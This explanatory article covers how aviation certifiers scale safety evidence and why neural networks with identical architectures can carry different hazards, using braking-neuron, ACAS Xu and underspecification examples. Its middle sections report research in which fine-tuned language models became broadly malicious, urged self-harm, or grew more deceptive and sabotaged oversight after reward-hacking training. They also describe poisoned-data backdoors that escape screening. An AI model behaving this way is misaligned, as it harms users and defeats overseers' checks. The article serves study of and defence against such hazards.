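# Auditing machine learning systems for hazards not visible in their architecture

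## How certifiers decide how much evidence a system needs

Safety certification is a decision by a public authority that a product, such as an airliner, a medical device or a railway signal, meets the authority's safety requirements. The maker supplies the evidence. Authorities ask for more of it when a failure could kill people, and less when the system is simple, when it closely resembles designs they have already approved, or when long use has shown what can go wrong with it.

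This arrangement is hard to apply to machine learning. A neural network gets its behaviour from numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and design diagrams don't show those numbers. It is therefore unclear whether the usual reasons for requiring less evidence ever apply to such a system, and what evidence could take their place when they don't. Answering both questions first requires understanding the ordinary rules, and aviation has a clear written version of them.

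The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that a large airplane's systems are safe enough. The circular is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The binding requirements are in section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations, which the FAA revised the same month through a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The agency matched the rule to its European counterpart as closely as it could, so much the same logic applies in Europe.

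### Severity classes and probability targets

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Aviation engineers use a narrower term, "failure condition", for a harmful state that failures or errors cause or contribute to, such as loss of cabin pressure at cruising altitude. The definition takes into account the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events.

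The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a ceiling on the likelihood of each. ("Hazardous" is the name of one class, and so means something more specific than "hazard".)

| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
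| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, distress or possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

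An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all airplanes of a type. For calculations, this means a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit would have roughly a one in twenty chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

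The figure has a rough-and-ready origin. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, preparing to certify Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that the airplane's own systems accounted for a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

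10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA has kept the value because airplanes designed under it have had an acceptable record. But the budget works only if engineers can name the catastrophic failure conditions and there are reasonably few of them.

The agency also does not decide a case on the calculated probability alone. If experience indicates that a condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

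### Depth of analysis, class by class

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic look at what would happen if each function of the airplane were lost or malfunctioned. It produces a list of failure conditions, each assigned to a class. How much the maker must do about each condition depends first on its class.

For failure conditions with no safety effect or a minor one, the FAA accepts an appraisal, which is a qualitative review of the design and installation showing that the system cannot disturb other functions. The manufacturer may even skip the functional hazard assessment for failures such as the loss of in-flight entertainment. More formal methods are needed only if the system is too complex, or too closely connected to other systems, for an appraisal to show that it is independent of them.

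For major conditions, appraisals and a satisfactory service history are usually enough if the system is similar to one on other airplanes and its failure would have the same effects. The maker has to list the differences and explain why the other system's history is relevant. Without such similarity, a system that is not complex needs a qualitative assessment, an argument without calculated probabilities that the condition is remote. For a complex system, engineers may also have to carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they take each part or function in turn and trace what happens when it fails. If the design depends on backups, they may add a fault tree, which starts from the bad outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The tree helps to show whether the backups are really separate.

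Each hazardous or catastrophic condition needs a detailed safety analysis, usually both qualitative and quantitative. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which is latent, meaning that nobody notices it when it occurs. If regular checks keep the chance that the latent failure is present down to 1 in 1,000, the other failure may occur no more than 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The maker must justify both numbers and show that the two failures are independent by looking for shared causes, such as a fire, a leaking fluid, a common power supply or a design mistake in both channels.

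The circular is a good model here because it allows an exception. For "very simple and conventional" installations, the FAA may accept from experienced engineering judgement and qualitative analysis alone that even a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. The maker then does not have to calculate a probability, even for a failure that would kill everyone aboard. The judgement rests on the amount of redundancy, the separation of the channels and the reliability record of the technology. Satisfactory service experience with similar systems on many airplanes may be enough if both the design and the operating conditions are closely similar.

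A complex system can also qualify for qualitative treatment, but this requires much more evidence. The maker has to establish true similarity in every relevant attribute, including installation, and show that the earlier design complies. That typically takes access to all of the earlier system's design data. The agency uses the word "may" in both cases, so it keeps its discretion.

### What each criterion saves

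These rules use three criteria. The first two are in the quoted phrase. The third appears throughout the circular's provisions on service history but has no heading of its own.

A system is *simple* if people can readily understand its operation and failures without analytical methods, and complex otherwise. Engineers can characterise a simple system's performance completely through exhaustive testing and direct inspection. With a complex or highly integrated system, they may be unable to determine all the possible states, or may have too many tests to run. The FAA then turns to development assurance, a planned set of checks on how the maker wrote the requirements, designed the system and built it.

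A design is *conventional* if its function, technology and intended use all closely match those of approved systems in common use. The earlier approvals already contain most of the argument for such a design, so the certifier can concentrate on the differences.

For a familiar system that is not complex, the maker can list the failure conditions from appraisals and from the service record of comparable systems. For a complex system, the maker has to work out systematically what any possible failure would do, alone and in combination with others. A service record also helps the maker estimate how often each known failure happens.

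The criteria depend on one another. One system's record of safe use is evidence about a new system only if the two are similar in the ways that affect safety, and that similarity is easier to judge when both systems are simple.

The history of the rules supports this reading. In the first version of the circular, the FAA (1982) said that airplane systems had grown so complex that conventional analysis, tests and historical data were sometimes no longer enough for a responsible judgement. In the 1988 revision, it traced the use of numerical probability analysis to similar difficulties and mentioned highly integrated designs, new technology and new applications of conventional technology. Detailed analysis was added for cases where the older way of judging had stopped working, and the exception for very simple and conventional installations covers cases where it still works.

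Other industries also use the criteria set out in the circular, and grading evidence by risk is widespread. The National Academies describe IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which has derived standards for cars and railways and a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Each higher level typically requires more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on design.

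None of this was written with machine learning in mind. The 2024 circular grew out of recommendations that a working group delivered in 2010, two years before the image classifier AlexNet helped make large neural networks popular. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. It expects its general rules, which require a system to do its job without unacceptable hazards, to remain adequate for trained systems. But it finds that the existing guidance on software and complex hardware, which tells makers how to show that they have met those rules, is inadequate.

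### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and θ (theta) is all the weights together.

The function is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A layer contains units side by side. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (also part of θ), and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A network's architecture is its visible design, which consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each, and how they connect. The architecture determines the form of f but not the values of θ.

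*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, has an example small enough to check by hand. The task is "exclusive or": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, return 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A network with two hidden units can do it:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 0, as it should be. For (0, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1. θ has nine numbers, including the multipliers equal to 1 and the constants equal to 0. Changing the 2 in the last line to a 1 makes the network compute ordinary "or", which returns 1 for (1, 1) as well, but a diagram of its units and connections would look the same.

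In practice nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training does it, using examples of inputs with the desired outputs and a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the network is. For the example above the loss is the average squared difference between the desired output f*(x) and the actual one over the four possible inputs:

J(θ) = ¼ Σ (f*(x) − f(x; θ))²

The computer starts from small random weights, calculates which small change to each of them would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent. Several settings of θ can solve the same task, and where the procedure ends up depends on the starting weights. According to the textbook, it would seldom arrive at whole numbers like those above. The training examples specify only the final output, not what the hidden layers should compute on the way.

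Large networks have millions or billions of weights. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and the National Academies point out that even zero loss on the training examples does not guarantee good performance on new inputs.

In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, whose weights keep changing. A learned system can go through approval as a finished product, but each retrained version needs its own safety assurance. The agency treats learning systems as a research topic for now.

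### Failures, errors and networks with no broken part

The FAA circular distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops or malfunctions. An error is a wrong action or omission by flight crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in a system's requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the agency does not count them as failures, and either can produce a failure condition.

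In one hypothetical case, a landing aid uses a camera and a neural network to locate the runway, and its training images included very few wet runways. One evening, glare off standing water leads the network to misplace the runway's edge by several metres. The airplane is now in a failure condition, even though nothing has stopped functioning. The camera is sharp, the processor computes correctly, and the stored weights match the approved file. The network would have given the same answer to the same image on the day it was approved.

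The closest term in the circular is "development error", though it fits awkwardly because no engineer wrote a wrong line of code. The National Academies better explain the mistake by locating it in the specification. An ordinary component has a written specification, while a learned component is specified by its training examples, which cannot cover every possible input. Car makers already have a standard, ISO 21448, for harm that arises when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

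Calling the problem an error has practical consequences. The FAA reserves its probability figures for contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable", such as parts that wear out at measurable rates. A flaw in θ is present in every copy from the first day, and how often it has an effect depends on how often the triggering input occurs, which may be unknown. Redundancy, the standard protection against broken parts, is also much less useful, because two computers running the same weights on the same image will make the same mistake. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent.

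The normal remedy for errors is development assurance, which depends on tracing each detail of a design back to a requirement. Trained networks don't allow this. The FAA writes in its roadmap that a large network may have thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to any higher-level requirement.

### Audit and certification

An audit is a structured search for hazards in a system, conducted by its developer or an outsider, with findings reported against stated criteria. An auditor can examine a system for which nobody is seeking approval, and can report a hazard that no regulation mentions. A certifier decides whether to approve a system by judging a narrower question, whether the applicant has shown compliance with the requirements. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant.

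Certification and auditing overlap in practice. The National Academies list certification and documentation as the last of eight steps in a typical functional safety assessment, and the first step, hazard analysis, is the kind of search that an audit involves. They also recommend something close to an internal audit, in which a team separate from those that specified and built a learned component checks it using test data the team collected itself.

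A certifier can skip most of the search for hazards when a device is simple and familiar. With a trained network, the search is harder to avoid and harder to carry out. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard tool, requires engineers to say in advance how a part can misbehave, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a trained system may not be "identified, or even identifiable".

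## How two networks with the same architecture can carry different hazards

A single artificial neuron is enough to show why a design diagram cannot settle whether a trained system is safe. Suppose a car uses one to decide when to brake for a stationary obstacle. The neuron receives the distance to the obstacle, d, in metres, and the closing speed, v, in metres per second, and computes a score:

s = w₁d + w₂v + b

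The car starts braking when s rises above zero and keeps braking until it stops. If the brakes take 8 m/s off its speed every second, it needs v²/16 metres to stop. Now take two settings of the three numbers:

- Neuron A has w₁ = −1, w₂ = 3 and b = 0, so it brakes when d is less than 3v.
- Neuron B has w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and b = 20, so it brakes when d is less than v + 20.

| Closing speed | Distance needed to stop | A brakes at | B brakes at | Outcome with B |
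|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 30 m | 30 m | Stops with 24 m to spare |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 60 m | 40 m | Stops with 15 m to spare |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 90 m | 50 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 100 m | 120 m | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 25 m/s |

Neuron A stops the car in time at any speed up to 48 m/s (about 173 km/h). Neuron B brakes too late at speeds above about 100 km/h. A reviewer with only the diagram would see two inputs, one unit and one output in both cases.

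Training would not necessarily choose the safe neuron. If every training example came from a test track at exactly 10 m/s, both neurons would give the score 30 − d on every example, and so would any other neuron with w₁ = −1 and 10w₂ + b = 30. More testing at 10 m/s could not distinguish them. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argued more generally in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that where training examples are missing, a model's behaviour depends entirely on assumptions built into the learning method, which can introduce a hazard.

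### Training runs that differ only in a random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the same thing happens in full-sized networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example closely resembles the braking neuron. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts depend only on that difference, so pairs of β and D that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

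For their main experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines the initial weights. On the ordinary test set, they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then tested them on corrupted versions of the same photographs. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's ordinary test score did not reliably predict its accuracy on them.

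The visible design and the choice of data affected accuracy more than the seed did, though. All the copies did badly on pixelated images, averaging 19.7%, while a larger model that had also trained on far more images averaged 55.5%. On images with altered brightness, the copies hardly differed. The seed's effect is still a problem for a certifier, because ordinary testing did not detect it.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in systems closer to safety-critical use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in their accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, although the team treats that result as exploratory. The team also used the language model BERT to build 100 versions of a model that rates how similar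 two sentences are. The versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The architecture evidently did not force the model to rely on gender.

These differences are separate from the problem of unrepresentative training data. If a runway-detection network was trained on very few images of wet runways, other copies trained the same way should share the weakness. Underspecification means that the copies can also have different weaknesses, so a thorough test of one copy is weaker evidence about the next than it appears. This matters when a maker wants to treat a retrained version as similar to an approved one.

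### Narrow training with broad effects

The seed experiments concerned accuracy. Later work on language models, networks that generate text, found that a small amount of extra training can change how a model behaves on subjects the training never touched. This extra training, called fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and leaves the architecture alone. (Many experiments train small add-on matrices instead, but engineers can fold these into the existing weights.)

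In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

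*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes a second dataset, used as a control. It contains the same insecure code, but the user explains that the code is for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Fine-tuning on that dataset did not make the model broadly misaligned. The two models had the same architecture and had learned to produce the same code, but only one had become dangerous in conversation.

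Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The team also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. More realistic data had weaker effects. Text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not make the model malicious in general.

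### How far the result holds up

The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and the same seed. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, before and after fine-tuning. If r is the rate of a behaviour before and r′ the rate after, the shift is

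Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. A rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5.

The controls barely shifted. With the harmful datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tasks. The team trained each combination only once, so the results don't show the variation between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found.

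Most studies measure the effect with a single number, the share of bad answers to a short list of open questions, and this misses a lot. By that measure, the insecure-code dataset had no effect on average on these eight models, but discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the more detailed test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the short list, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two models can therefore share an architecture and an overall misalignment score and still present different hazards.

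The measured misalignment rate also depends on how researchers grade the answers, which they usually have another language model do. In *Position*, a critique of the field's methods, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-graded the same answers with different graders and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and found misalignment in about 5% of coherent answers. A low reported rate may therefore be weak evidence about whether the training data was harmful.

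Studies also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues used about 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which suggests that a remedy needs little data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned one model. They reproduced the misalignment, but the quick recovery they first saw largely disappeared once the good and bad answers were of similar length. Together, these studies support the claim that narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly, but they don't support any particular figure for how often it will.

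### Competing explanations

Engineers might be able to predict which training is dangerous if they understood why the effect occurs. Wang and colleagues trace it to "misaligned personas", patterns of internal activity associated with villainous characters. Strengthening one such pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related patterns in four open models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing persona-related activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If this account is right, the potential for harm was already in the weights when the model still behaved well.

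Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. In that study, the misaligned model assigned a harmful sentence about the same probability as the original model did before it was trained to be a helpful assistant. One of OpenAI's results is hard to explain this way. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, even though it had much less safety training to lose.

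Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect is ordinary generalisation. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Putting the same content into another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, the harmfulness of its answers showed no such relation to distance. They conclude, against the persona account, that fine-tuning does something different from switching the model to an evil persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise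 used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave afterwards.

The persona and generalisation accounts may both be partly right, because a prompt that resembles the training data could be more likely to activate a persona. Each explanation rests on different models and data, as Domingues and colleagues point out, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. In all of them, the cause lies in the weights and the data, and the predictions that work require access to a model's internal activity, so an architecture diagram would not help to explain or predict the hazard.

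### Why inspecting the training data is not enough

Because the hazard comes from training, a certifier could look for it in the training data, but may not find it. An attacker can bias a model by deliberately corrupting, or poisoning, its data while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. With conventional software, security tools can flag an unauthorised change to the code.

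Reading the data before training also has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass screening. A dataset that does little harm alone may also become harmful when combined with another. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A small model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, about as often as before training. Mixing in clean examples raised that rate to 15.7%, while the rate without the trigger stayed at its original level. An auditor who tested the poisoned data by training a model on it alone would have underestimated the hazard, as would one who tested the finished model without the trigger.

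*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some deliberately planted backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training examples cannot use cryptography to stop a defender from reconstructing the trigger condition, provided the defender has enough examples of inputs that do and don't set it off. Both results concern adversaries, and they don't imply that accidental hazards are equally hard to find or that auditors will miss the hazards researchers plant in test models to evaluate audits.

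### What a design review can still settle

A certifier can still see some hazards in the architecture diagram. If the braking neuron received only the distance and not the speed, for example, it would always start braking at the same distance, whatever its weights. To stop from 40 m/s, it would have to brake 100 metres before every obstacle, even at walking pace.

Architecture can also affect how a network responds to training. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that fine-tuning hardly changed, is unusual in that only 16 of its 64 layers use standard full attention. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had less effect for that reason. If so, the result shows less about the model's safety than about the method.

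The more important hazards visible in a system's design are usually outside the network. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a component's dependability, meaning how rarely it makes mistakes, from the safety of the system around it. It cites a review which found that about 40% of safety methods for car software do not apply to machine learning, so most still do.

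Varshney and Alemzadeh list four general strategies for safety: leaving a hazard out of the design, adding margins, making sure the system fails safely, and procedural safeguards such as training and posted warnings. A reviewer can check much of this without knowing any weights. For instance, the car with neuron B could have a second radar and a fixed rule that brakes whenever d is less than v²/16 + 10. At 30 m/s the rule would act at 66 metres, and the car would stop with 10 metres to spare. The reviewer can also see if the backup is missing or shares a radar with the neuron. The rule would not prevent the opposite failure, in which the neuron brakes for no reason on a motorway.

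For a language model that acts on a computer, the equivalent questions are about what it can access. A model with no network connection cannot send data to an outside computer by itself, and one that cannot make payments cannot empty an account. If nothing carries over between sessions, a malicious instruction in a document the model reads on Monday cannot affect its work on Tuesday. The table separates what the design shows from what depends on the weights.

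| Question | What the design shows | What depends on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What information reaches the network? | Which sensors, files and messages it receives | How each input affects the output |
| What can its outputs do? | Which controls, tools and accounts it can operate | When and how it will use them |
| What can it keep or send? | Whether it has memory and a network connection | What it will store or transmit |
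| Is there a backup? | Whether the backup has its own sensors and method | Whether two trained networks fail on the same inputs |
| What happens when the network is unsure? | Whether a person or a simpler system takes over | Whether it reports low confidence when it is wrong |

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low, but they warn that confidence scores mean little in regions with few training examples. A system may therefore include this fallback in its design but never use it.

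A design review can therefore settle less about a system that can do more. The braking neuron can fail only by braking when it shouldn't or not braking when it should, and an engineer can protect against both without knowing the weights. If a language model has a command line, an email account and a network connection, a reviewer can list those tools but not every harmful sequence of actions they make possible.

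## What simplicity means for a neural network

Certifiers ask for less evidence about a simple system, so makers have good reason to argue that their networks are simple. Aviation documents contain three tests of simplicity: whether people can understand the system, whether engineers can check it in all conditions, and how many ways an error could spread between its parts. A network can do well on one test and badly on another. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a good test case because engineers have built it both as a table of numbers and as a set of neural networks.

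### The example: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of systems that prevent mid-air collisions. About once a second, it gives the aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or turn left or right, either gently (1.5 degrees per second) or sharply (3 degrees per second). It chooses the advisory using seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, the speeds of both, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

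*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the original design, a table that holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million situations. The aircraft follows the advisory with the best score. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, and the team estimated that it would have to shrink below about 120 megabytes to run on older aircraft computers. Modern computers could hold it easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The team therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, in effect replacing the problem of certifying hardware with a machine learning problem.

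The first network that Julian and colleagues built needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a rounded value of the time until loss of vertical separation. This left five inputs for each network. According to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper about proving properties of these networks, each has six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. (Julian and colleagues describe small networks with 45 units per layer.) Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so each network has about 13,300 weights and the whole set has about 600,000.

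### Can people understand it?

The FAA defines a system as complex if people need analytical methods to understand how it works, how it can fail, or what its failures would do. The agency sets no numerical threshold and leaves the decision to the judgement of experienced engineers.

A neural network can be simple under this definition. Anyone can understand a single neuron that brakes when d is less than 3v, and a reader can trace all four inputs through the "exclusive or" network by hand. ACAS Xu is much harder to understand. A reader could print out the weights of one of its networks but would learn little from them. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), from a project that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concludes that extracted weights do not describe a network's intended behaviour and that people cannot reason by hand about large networks.

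Engineers often study ACAS Xu through maps. A map shows the aircraft from above and colours each point by the advisory the system would give if another aircraft were there. Each map is easy to read, but it varies only the other aircraft's position, so covering the remaining inputs would take an enormous number of maps. If people need such maps to understand a system, it is complex by the FAA's definition.

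The original table also fails this test, since nobody can comprehend 600 million numbers. But engineers understand how the table was made, including the penalties they chose for behaviour such as ending an alert too early. The networks reflect those choices only as far as they copy the table accurately.

*Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017), a study for the FAA, uses a slightly different definition: a system is complex if its many interconnected parts make it difficult for "humans, supplemented by tools" to understand, analyse or predict. A better analysis tool would make ACAS Xu less complex in this sense, whereas the FAA's definition counts the system as complex because it needs such a tool.

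### Can engineers check every case?

The industry standard DO-254 has a more demanding definition of simplicity for electronic hardware, and the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply it. A maker may classify a custom chip as simple only if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, "with no anomalous behavior". Any other chip is complex. For a simple chip, the maker still has to define the functions, verify them completely, control versions and check that the finished chip matches the design, but can submit far less documentation. The rule covers a neural network directly only if the maker builds it into such a chip, but the same idea makes sense for software.

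The circular lists criteria for the assessment, and a maker may propose others. The table applies them to one ACAS Xu network.

| Criterion | One ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|
| Number and simplicity of functions | One function, scoring five advisories |
| Number and simplicity of interfaces | Five numbers in, five numbers out |
| Simplicity of the data or signal processing | Very simple in each unit, but not in the network as a whole |
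| Independence of functions, blocks or stages | Poor, since each layer depends on everything before it |
| Synchronous or asynchronous design | Depends on the chip, and either would work |
| Number of independent clocks | One is enough |
| Number of state machines, and of their states and transitions | None needed for the calculation, since the network has no memory |
| Independence between state machines | Does not arise |

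The network does well on most of these criteria and badly on independence. When Julian and colleagues tried to speed up their large network by deleting the connections with the smallest weights, the advisories changed in scattered places across the whole range of encounters. This happened because a change in an early layer can affect everything after it, so an engineer cannot test one block, approve it and move on to the next. The FAA warns that an item built entirely from simple items may itself be complex.

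That leaves checking the network as a whole. Suppose each of the five inputs is a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. The number of possible inputs is then

(2¹⁶)⁵ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

At a billion tests a second, running all the tests for one network would take about 38 million years. The table rounds every situation to the nearest of its 120 million entries, so a computer working at the same speed could check them all in under a second.

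Precision accounts for part of the difference, and the maker can round the network's inputs too. With ten bits per input, directions would come in steps of about a third of a degree, and the 2⁵⁰ tests would take 13 days. Exhaustive testing is feasible for a network with very few inputs if the maker accepts slightly coarser ones. It is infeasible for a network that uses a camera, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

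Running every case also doesn't show that every answer is correct, since someone has to supply the right answers. The table is the obvious standard for ACAS Xu, but it is an imperfect one for most real situations, because nearly all of them fall between its entries. The large network differed from the table in 2.02% of the table's situations, yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were less likely with the network (1.27 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter) than with the table (1.55 × 10⁻⁴). Julian and colleagues explain this by the network's smoother behaviour between the table's entries.

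As a shortcut, developers of ordinary software measure whether their tests have run every part of the program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

### How many ways can an error spread?

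Sheard and colleagues wanted a number that would tell the FAA when an aircraft's electronics are too complex to assure. They began with measures of size, such as lines of code, but could not establish a clear link to safety. They decided to measure the safety argument instead. As Sheard (2017), in *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance*, explains, reviewers have to follow up every way in which an error could pass from one component to another. The team's formula counts these error paths:

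C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ F(i, j, k) × N(i, j, k)

Here i runs over the system's operating modes (such as take-off and landing), j over its components, and k over the outlets of each component. F is the number of different failures that can leave through an outlet in a given mode. N is the fan-out, the number of other components that those failures can reach. One of the team's examples is a wheel-braking system with 20 components. In it, two command units each have an outlet through which one failure can reach three other components. These outlets contribute 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 to the system's total of 34.

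To turn the count into a limit, the team estimated that reviewing 1,000 error paths takes between 2.4 and 7.8 staff-years. They assumed a budget of 50 staff-years, about half of what the FAA spent certifying the Boeing 787. That budget covers about 6,400 error paths at the slow rate and about 21,000 at the fast rate. The team would consider a system below the lower figure assurable, one above the higher figure too complex, and anything in between borderline.

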